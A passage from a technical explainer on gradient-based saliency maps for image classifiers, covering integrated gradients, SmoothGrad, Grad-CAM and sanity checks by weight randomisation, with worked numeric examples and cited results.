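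People also tolerated maps that were too large more than maps that were too small. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map extended beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered too little. This is a problem for the check on classifiers, because people may accept a map that covers both the cat and the rug beneath it as a map of the cat.

People were also more likely to accept a map that extended beyond the object when a high threshold hid the weaker values outside the object. A developer could therefore make such a map more convincing by raising the threshold, without changing the model or the attribution.

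The participants judged only whether the map matched the object, not whether the model was sound. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a related method that produces smooth, coarse patches, so the numbers may not apply to the speckled maps from input gradients. In practice, people also usually see one version of a map rather than nine. When Zhao and colleagues showed participants a single version in early experiments, the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order in which the maps appeared.

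### What the viewer needs to know

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling every map with the class, its score and the meaning of the signs. A viewer who doesn't know the class may mistake a map of the dog score for an explanation of the answer "cat". If the map has two colours, the viewer also needs to know which colour marks negative derivatives, and that these are not evidence against the class.

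The label should also describe the scaling. For a map made with absolute values and a cap, it could read: "Sensitivity of the cat score (7.4, highest of all classes). Brightness shows the largest absolute derivative among red, green and blue. The top 1% of pixels are white. Each map is scaled separately." Without the last sentence, someone comparing a watermarked photograph with a clean one could assume that two equally bright corners are equally sensitive, even if the derivatives in one are a thousand times smaller.

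## Where does the local gradient miss what matters, and what do its variants repair?

An input gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in a single image. It can be zero for content that the decision depends on, and it can differ sharply between two images that look the same. Careful drawing and labelling cannot fix these problems. Several methods try to address them by combining many gradients or by differentiating with respect to something other than the pixels. Most of these methods require a choice that the plain gradient does not, such as a reference image or a noise level, and their maps depend partly on that choice.

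### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the first problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0 the ReLU receives 1, so f is 0. Both x and f then increase together until they reach 1. Beyond that point the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs zero, so f stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although f would fall from 1 to 0 if x went back to 0. The function is *saturated* there, because the input has already had its full effect.

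Suppose a watermark in the corner of a photograph affects the cat score, but the effect levels off once the watermark is clearly visible. On a photograph with a clear watermark, the gradient in the corner would be zero, so the map would be dark there even though removing the watermark would change the score. The corner would be bright on a photograph without a watermark. Someone who looked only at maps of watermarked photographs would therefore miss the watermark's effect on the score.

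### Gradient times input

A simple variant multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear classifier, this product, called *gradient times input*, equals the pixel's contribution to the score. In a neural network it is only an estimate, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of the change in the output if the input were set to zero. The same paper shows that layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the score backward through the layers by fixed rules, reduces to gradient times input in piecewise linear networks.

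Multiplication does nothing for saturation. At x = 2 the result is 2 × 0 = 0.

Another difficulty is that the products of gradient and input need not add up to the score. Take the three-pixel score S = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5·x3. For the image (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), the gradient is (2, 2, −0.5), and multiplying it by the pixel values gives 1.6, 1.2 and −0.2. These add up to 2.6, but the score is 0.6. The missing −2 comes from the constant −1 inside the ReLU, multiplied by the 2 in front of it. Such a constant is called a *bias*, and gradient times input assigns it to no pixel. The first pixel therefore gets 1.6 in the map, although setting it to zero would lower the score by only 0.8.

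Replacing derivatives with differences is one way to avoid both problems. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) proposes DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input. In the one-input example with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output falls by 1. Backpropagation would use the derivative, 0, but DeepLIFT uses the ratio, 0.5, and so assigns x the full change of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios don't obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different DeepLIFT attributions. That is a serious defect in a check on what a model has learned, because the difference would come from the network's construction rather than its behaviour.

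### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues keep ordinary gradients but collect them at many images. They choose a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, and move in a straight line from it to the photograph. If the baseline is a black image, the line consists of copies of the photograph that brighten steadily from black. The *integrated gradient* of a pixel is

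(pixel's value − its baseline value) × average of its derivative along the line

For the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole rise in f. The plain gradient uses only the last point of the line, where f is already flat.

For the three-pixel image and a black baseline, the gate opens when the brightness reaches 1/1.4, or about 71%, of its final value. The derivatives of the first two pixels are 2 on the remaining 29% of the line and zero before that, so their average is about 0.57:

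| Pixel | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradient, black baseline | Integrated gradient, white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.46 | −0.4 |
| x2 = 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.34 | −0.8 |
| x3 = 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | 2.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

The integrated gradients from black add up to 0.6, exactly the difference between the image's score and the black image's score of 0. This property, called *completeness*, holds for any baseline. A program can only approximate the average by sampling points on the line, so comparing the sum with the difference in scores is a useful check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the two within 5% of each other, and they recommend adding points when the gap is larger.

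Passing this check does not mean that the explanation is right, since an attribution of 0.2 to every pixel would also add up to 0.6. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a prediction gives one equation with one unknown per feature. Researchers therefore add axioms, which Wang and colleagues consider desirable but possibly insufficient for a meaningful explanation.

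Sundararajan and colleagues argued from such axioms that their method is the natural choice. One axiom is that a variable the function ignores gets zero attribution. Another is that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy the full set, and that only the straight path always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It gives corrected versions with additional axioms, so the mathematical argument holds for someone who accepts those too.

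It is unclear why satisfying a set of axioms should make integrated gradients answer a viewer's question. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to x1. Switching the variables from baseline to input one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective". Most of the axioms also don't require the straight line that integrated gradients follow from baseline to input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a different path and notes that any path keeps all the original properties except possibly symmetry.

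Integrated gradients also don't fix some cases of zero gradient. For the darker three-pixel image (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), the gate is closed along the whole line from black, so the first two pixels still get zero, even though raising both by 0.1 would open the gate. The method accounts only for the change in score between the baseline and the image, so it can miss the effect of changing the image in other ways.

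In a real network, the flat part of the line is rarely perfectly flat. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) treats the idea that the steep part dominates the result as an assumption to be tested. Completeness only guarantees that the attributions from the flat part add up to a small number. Individual pixels could still get large positive or negative attributions there, as long as these nearly cancel.

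### The choice of baseline

The last column of the table uses the same network and image, but a white baseline. The white image scores 1.5, so the attributions now account for the photograph scoring 0.9 less than white, and every sign is reversed. Each column is correct for its own baseline, and the question of which pixels raised the score has no answer until a baseline is specified.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys no signal. The second condition matters because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope could have an elephant score of zero, and attributions from that baseline could contain artefacts of the photograph. A black image and random noise both meet the conditions, but Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly.

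When the baseline is black, a black pixel receives no attribution because the first factor in the formula is zero, as with the black ball in a map multiplied by pixel values. A black watermark would therefore receive no attribution.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested how saliency maps are affected when the same images are represented by different pixel values. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. They built a second network for the shifted digits with the same weights, changing only the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. Both networks give identical outputs for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

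The plain gradient maps of the two networks were identical, but the gradient-times-input maps were not. In the three-pixel example, the shift changes the image to (−0.2, −0.4, −0.6) but leaves the gradient at (2, 2, −0.5), so the products become −0.4, −0.8 and 0.3. These match the white-baseline column because zero now means white. Integrated gradients changed in the same way when the baseline was an array of zeros, but not when it was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both versions.

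Kindermans and colleagues then added a pattern of checkered boxes to every digit instead of a constant, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. This time the integrated-gradient maps changed for both baselines and showed the checks. They also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift meant to make the cat appear in a digit's gradient-times-input map.

The failure comes from choosing the baseline's numbers without regard to what they depict, not from averaging gradients along a line. If the program adds the checkered pattern to the baseline as well as to the images, every difference and every point on the line corresponds to the original, and so do the attributions. Developers can choose a baseline this way by accident. They often subtract the average training colour from each image before it enters the network, so an array of zeros represents that average colour, even if the caption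 under the map describes it differently.

### Why the maps are grainy

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues gradually altered a photograph, so slightly that people could not tell the final copy from the original, and tracked the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the three derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

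In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and these jumps compound with depth. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLUs in each layer, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2. The gradient changed gradually from one value to the next in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

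The correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs provably falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. A gradient is a sum over all the routes through the network whose gates are open. If half the gates in each layer are open for the first input, and half of those are also open for the second, then a route through ten layers that is open for the first input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being open for the second. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to roughly 1/√L when combined with standard rescaling.

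The proof covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It also assumes that only half of the gates open for one input are open for the other, whereas two nearly identical photographs would share far more of them. The proof explains why depth encourages unstable gradients, but one has to measure how unstable they are in a particular trained classifier, as Smilkov and colleagues did.

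### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suggest that much of the speckle consists of meaningless local variation, and that an average over similar images would be more informative. Their method, *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × sum of the gradient maps of n noisy copies

The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the experiments, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the best pictures, although the ideal level depended on the image. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the picture.

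With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, the gate in the three-pixel example is open for about 97% of the noisy copies of (0.8, 0.6, 0.4). The averaged gradient is about (1.94, 1.94, −0.5), close to the plain one. For the darker image (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), the gate is open for about 32% of the copies, and the averaged gradient is about (0.64, 0.64, −0.5). The plain gradient was zero for the first two pixels of this image, so averaging reveals an influence that they have only once a small change opens the gate.

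SmoothGrad would not help in the saturated one-input example. If x can range from 0 to 2, noise of 15% of that range has a standard deviation of 0.3, and only about one noisy copy in 2,300 would fall below 1, where f has a slope. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients address different problems, and Smilkov and colleagues also combined them. The combination keeps the weaknesses of the method whose maps are averaged. In the input-shift test, SmoothGrad maps changed whenever the maps being averaged did.

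Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged coherence partly by whether the highlights lay on the object rather than the background. This is the wrong way to choose a method or a noise level for checking whether the model uses the object, because, like the localisation contest, it penalises a map that correctly shows reliance on something else.

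Averaging also changes what the map describes. With enough copies, the SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a different function, the average score over noisy versions of the image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this function a surrogate and dispute that the speckle is meaningless. They argue that a grainy map accurately reflects how ReLU networks can react to abrupt changes in single pixels.

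To test the idea, they trained networks that differed only in how far they had rounded off the sharp corner of the ReLU. Sharper corners gave grainier gradients on small pictures of clothing and on two collections of photographs, with ten repetitions each. They measured grain by the map's average spatial frequency, which is high when values alternate from pixel to pixel. The explanation gap is their term for the difference in grain between the original network's map and the surrogate's.

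This is good evidence that the grain comes partly from the network's design. But the gap measures only how much fine detail was lost, not whether any of it mattered to a decision. When checking a classifier, the loss matters most if the spurious signal is itself faint and fine, such as a scanner's characteristic texture. Noise of 15% could mask that texture in every copy, leaving no trace of it in the average. Comparing the averaged map with the plain one at several noise levels would at least show what disappears.

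SmoothGrad also adds some noise to the map. In half the noisy copies, a white pixel becomes brighter than white, which is impossible in a real photograph. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such values and puts the proportion at up to 12.6%.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function makes the gradient map less grainy without using a surrogate, and so does training on noisy images, which Smilkov and colleagues also tried. Both methods produce a different classifier, so they are options for a developer who is still building the model, but not for someone checking one already in use.

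### Grad-CAM

The most widely used alternative stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network's late layers produce *feature maps*, small grids of numbers that record where in the image, and how strongly, each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a map from these grids as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and store the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
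2. Compute the derivative of the chosen class score with respect to every number in those feature maps.
3. Average the derivatives over all positions in each feature map. The result is that map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the products, position by position.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and colour it.

A Grad-CAM map is smooth because it has few values, on a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. For one of these networks, VGG-16, they compared boxes drawn from Grad-CAM with boxes drawn from plain gradient maps in the ImageNet localisation task. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM was wrong on 56.5% of images and the gradient maps on 61.1%, even though the gradient method also used a segmentation program. As with the earlier localisation results, finding the object doesn't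 show that the network used it.

Grad-CAM averages the derivatives across each feature map, which can hide differences in sign between cells. Suppose a map's four cells contain 4, 0, 0 and 2, and the class score's derivatives with respect to them are 1, 0, 0 and −0.6. The average derivative is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives the cells 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.2. The last cell appears to moderately support the class, although more activation there would lower the score. HiResCAM, a later method, multiplies each cell by its own derivative and gets 4, 0, 0 and −1.2. The two methods agree in networks that average each late feature map over all positions immediately before the final scores, because the derivative is then the same in every cell of a map.

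Grad-CAM's coarse grid also obscures small details. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. A watermark of 22 by 22 pixels has the area of about two of these cells, and would fill less than half of one cell on a 7-by-7 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat without indicating why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. They add detail by multiplying the map by one from guided backpropagation, which also discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. However, fine detail in the resulting picture doesn't prove that it reflects the trained model.

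Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, measured the effect of the grid on a classifier of brain scans with an accuracy of 97.9%. Its last feature maps had 8 by 8 cells. They recorded how often the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour that experts had outlined:

| Tumour type | Average share of image | Cells covered | Brightest point inside tumour |
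|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% of scans |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% |
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% |

For pituitary tumours, a pixel chosen at random would have done about as well. HiResCAM, which omits the averaging, still reached only 5.7% on the same scans, so most of the difficulty remained. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target should span about two cells by two, because the brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell and a smaller target may fall between centres. Their method reached 7.3% for pituitary tumours using the last layer alone, and 27.7% after they added an earlier layer with 30 by 30 cells.

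Tumour size doesn't fully explain where the brightest point falls. Gliomas cover nearly as many grid cells as meningiomas, but the brightest point falls inside them far less often. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may respond to swelling around a glioma, outside the outline. If so, a peak outside the outline correctly shows what the classifier used. When a Grad-CAM peak falls beside a small tumour, a viewer can't tell whether the classifier used the surroundings or used the tumour and the grid was too coarse to show it.

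### Transformers and image-text models

Many recent classifiers are *vision transformers*, which cut the photograph into square patches and repeatedly update a list of numbers for each patch. Weights called attention determine how much each patch's update depends on the other patches. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad work unchanged, because a transformer's output is a differentiable function of the pixels. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the feature maps, usually the patches' numbers arranged in a grid. The attention weights can also be displayed as a map, but they describe only how information moves between patches within the network, and some researchers have argued that they are not enough to explain a prediction.

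Image-text models also change which output is differentiated. In CLIP, the class score measures how well the picture matches a short text, so a map depends on the text's wording. Models that answer questions in sentences have no class score, so the user has to choose something to differentiate, such as the probability of the answer's first word. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that gradients through the visual part of such a model are an unreliable guide to what caused the answer, because the answer also depends on how the visual information interacts with the language.

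They compared gradient-based maps with *greedy search*. The search divides the image into 64 regions, tries each one on an otherwise blank picture, keeps the one that helps the output most, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. To score a ranking, they add the regions in order and average the probability of the original answer along the way. A high score means that the first few regions are enough to recover the answer. In the question-answering tests, LLaVA-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, stands in for the plain gradient:

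| Model and task | Gradient-based method | Its score | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ordinary classifier | Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| CLIP with a convolutional image network | Plain gradient | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, questions about objects | LLaVA-CAM | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, questions about objects | LLaVA-CAM | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The search does best in every case, but it has an advantage because it picks regions by almost the same quantity that the score measures. It also relies on mostly blank pictures, which the models may process in unusual ways. The figures support the view that a gradient is a poor guide to which regions are enough for an answer, but they don't show that gradients are worse guides for newer kinds of model, since the gap is widest for the two convolutional networks.

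Ranking 64 regions takes about 4,000 runs of the model per image. Gu and colleagues also propose a search for a single small set of regions, which takes about 165 runs. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the search took 15.8 seconds per image, compared with 11.3 for LLaVA-CAM, but used roughly a quarter as much memory. The search needs only the model's outputs, as does covering patches one at a time.

### What each method requires

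The costs below are for one map of one output. A gradient computation is one forward and one backward pass.

| Method | What it asks of the model and the user | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Access to the weights | 1 gradient computation | Zero where the score is flat; can change sharply between images that look alike |
| Gradient times input | Access to the weights; pixel values in which zero means absence | 1 gradient computation | Zero where the score is flat; leaves out biases; changes with the encoding of the pixels |
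| Integrated gradients | Access to the weights; a baseline | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Changes with the baseline; gives nothing to pixels that match it |
| SmoothGrad | Access to the weights; a noise level | About 50 gradient computations | Describes a smoothed score; can erase faint, fine signals |
| Grad-CAM | Access to the weights; late features arranged in a grid | 1 forward pass and part of a backward pass | Cannot resolve anything smaller than a few cells; averaging can hide opposing effects |
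| Region search | Outputs only; a division into regions and a filler for hidden ones | About 165 to 4,000 forward passes | Relies on partly blank pictures unlike the training data |

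## Do the maps change when the model changes?

A saliency map is informative about a classifier only if it depends on that classifier. If a program drew the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map would show nothing about what the trained network had learned, even if it neatly outlined the object in the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

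### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Weight randomisation* starts with a trained network and its map for one image. The tester replaces the weights of the last layer, the one nearest the class scores, with random numbers and recomputes the map. The tester then does the same for the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and repeated the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

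*Label shuffling* compares two networks of the same design, one trained on the correct labels and the other on the same images with the labels randomly permuted. Nothing in an image predicts its shuffled label, so the second network has to memorise the training images. Adebayo and colleagues trained it to more than 95% accuracy on those images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

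Both tests need a measure of how alike two maps are. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares maps A and B one small window at a time:

SSIM = [(2·μA·μB + C1) ÷ (μA² + μB² + C1)] × [(2·σAB + C2) ÷ (σA² + σB² + C2)]

Here μ is the mean value in the window and σ² is the variance. The covariance, σAB, is positive when high values in one map coincide with high values in the other. C1 and C2 are constants that keep the divisions stable. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. If their patterns are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM.

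*Spearman's rank correlation* sorts the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. Taking absolute values first can change the result completely. If three pixels have the values 3, −2 and 1 in one map and −3, 2 and −1 in the other, the rank correlation is −1. With absolute values, both maps become 3, 2 and 1, and the correlation is 1.

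As a baseline, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs. Both measures were within 0.001 of zero.

### How each method fared

Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass. The case for Grad-CAM depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as maps from the methods that failed.

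The clearest failure was *guided backpropagation*, which changes the backward rule for ReLUs. It passes a derivative back only if both the derivative and the ReLU's input are positive, and otherwise replaces it with zero. At a ReLU whose input is positive, ordinary backpropagation passes back a derivative of −0.6 unchanged, while guided backpropagation replaces it with 0. The resulting pictures look cleaner than gradient maps, but they no longer show the derivative of the class score.

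Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed under weight randomisation, even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues show maps for a child's X-ray, taken from a contest to predict age from bones. The maps from a trained network and an entirely random one are virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who approved of the first would also have to approve of the second. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed this test. Shuffling the labels visibly changed the guided maps, but they still marked most of the digit as positive.

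Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird in their maps of a junco photograph after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high for absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline persists because both methods multiply by the pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the product.

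Sundararajan and Taly had already replied to an earlier workshop paper that reported similar results for integrated gradients. About 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero from any network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. For two lists of random positive numbers, it exceeds 0.8 if half the entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Multiplying the digits by random numbers gave 0.42, so the remaining correlation came from the digits themselves.

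Integrated gradients therefore do depend on the weights, but the dependence is mostly in the signs. A display that uses absolute values hides it.

### Why an edge detector looks convincing

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in an image, without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially to maps from guided backpropagation and its variants.

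They also showed how a network can produce edges in its gradient map without learning anything. In their example, the network slides one 3-by-3 grid of weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel away from the border falls under the grid at nine positions, and its derivative is the sum of the weights that cover it at positions where the ReLU's input is positive. In an evenly grey area, the nine inputs are either all positive or all not, so every pixel there has the same derivative. Near an edge, only some are positive, so the derivative differs and the edge shows up in the map, even when the weights are random.

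An edge detector applied to a photograph of a cat outlines the cat, and someone who hopes the classifier relies on the cat will probably take this as confirmation. Edges can also cause a false alarm, because a watermark has sharp outlines too and would appear in the picture whether or not the classifier used it.

### When both models should give the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail this check because of the task. A trained network should use the handwritten digit in an image, and a random network may well respond to it too, because the digit is the only object there. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main object near the centre.

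They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. On an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave a clearly different map for this network than for a random one. In another, the image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted whichever object determined the label.

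The same held for pairs of small photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. One pair, labeled "espresso", showed an espresso beside a baboon. The map for the trained network, which was about 77% accurate, had positive values only on the espresso, while the map for a random network had them on both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, and may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

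Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The method is still not safe to use, because it gave the same map for a trained and a random network on the children's X-rays, and a person checking a new classifier doesn't know in advance whether that will happen again.

The design of the network matters as well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three programs that find and label objects in photographs. They used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each, and rated by eye how much the maps changed on 15 detections when the weights were randomised. On EfficientDet-D0, the maps from all four methods changed equally clearly. This detector has no ReLUs,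 so guided backpropagation's altered rule for them never applies and the method gives the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, guided backpropagation and its SmoothGrad version got the lowest ratings. Randising its weights also produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised the SSIM. These results suggest running the tests on the classifier and the kind of images under examination, instead of relying on a method's general reputation.

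### Noise and surviving features

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in using SSIM to measure how much the maps change. SSIM is close to zero whenever two maps are uncorrelated, and random noise is uncorrelated with everything, so a program that ignored the classifier and output fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are noisy, so noise may account for some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights.

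Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map *should* stay partly the same when layers are randomised from the top, because the lower layers remain trained. If those layers don't react to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should be dark in the maps both before and after randomisation. Features that strongly activate the trained layers will probably also dominate the output when the layers above are random. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones.

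Binder and colleagues compared the ranking of methods from weight randomisation with the ranking from a second test, in which they blurred the regions that each map marked as most important and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients on the blurring test, but worse under randomisation. Blurring has its own problems, since it produces unnatural images, but it at least tests the trained model. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the maps, not to rank the methods that pass.

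*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. The averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods the most, as expected if noise had been helping them. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

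The other version measures how much more disordered the map's values become once the whole network is random, instead of measuring similarity. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients. No method was best across all the networks and data sets, and purely random attributions did not always rank last, which is a bad sign for the measure. Every method's maps changed to some degree, and Hedström and colleagues count that as passing the yes-or-no test, so a pass means very little.

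The choice of similarity measure still affects the results in recent work. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG-16 network and compared the maps before and after. For gradient maps, the similarity was 0.19, 0.42 or 0.35, depending on the measure.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Researchers continue to use weight randomisation to vet maps. *FedXCrop* (2026), which concerns classifiers of crop disease, applied it to 40 photographs from four apple classes. The table gives the rank correlation with the trained model's maps:

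| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* goes further than the figures support when it concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. The correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.32 when four more trained blocks become random, so most of the resemblance depended on something those blocks had learned. However, the final layer turns the network's features into a diagnosis. A map that barely changes when that layer is random may show which leaf textures the network can detect, but it is poor evidence of which ones the network uses to tell one disease from another.

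The meaning of a failure therefore depends on which layers were randomised and on the task. If the map stays the same when every weight is random, it cannot help anyone judge what this network has learned from these images, though it could still reflect the network's architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues note. If only the upper layers are random, some similarity is legitimate.

Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. Suppose a program computed a classifier's gradient correctly and then shifted every value ten pixels to the left. Its maps would change with the weights as much as the correct ones do, but they would always mark the wrong place.

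*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes measuring changes in the backward calculation instead of the map. It compares the routes that the calculation takes through two networks, with a distance of 0 for identical calculations and 1 for calculations with no route in common. After a vision transformer was fully randomised, the maps from one form of layer-wise relevance propagation still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, but the two calculations were about as far apart as those of two random networks. The calculation contained information about the weights that was lost when the program reduced it to one number per pixel. This is useful to someone designing a better method, but it doesn't help a person who sees only the map.

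*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses randomised networks as a statistical control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on randomised versions of the network, and accepting a finding only if it stands out from the results on those versions. For a gradient map, one could measure what share of the total brightness lies in the watermarked corner and compare it with the shares from a hundred random networks. The comparison would filter out brightness that comes only from the watermark's sharp edges. The paper describes this test as a low bar, and its trial of the idea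 used a different technique, in which a small model is trained to read information out of a network's internal values.

### Different maps for the same predictions

Maps can also change when the predictions don't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites two 2019 papers. One found that minor changes to an image can make its saliency map unstable. The other constructed images for which the network's output stays the same while the map changes arbitrarily. Retraining the same design from different random starting weights can also radically alter the explanations.

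This is possible because a prediction depends on the value of the score, while a gradient map depends on its slope, which can differ greatly between almost identical images. *Playing the Network Backward* mentions a proposal to defend against such manipulation by replacing ReLUs with smoother functions.

When retraining changes the map, the new map may still be correct, because the new network may rely on different content. But its gradients could also have changed while it relies on the same content, and the two maps alone don't show which happened.

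### Maps from the model's supplier

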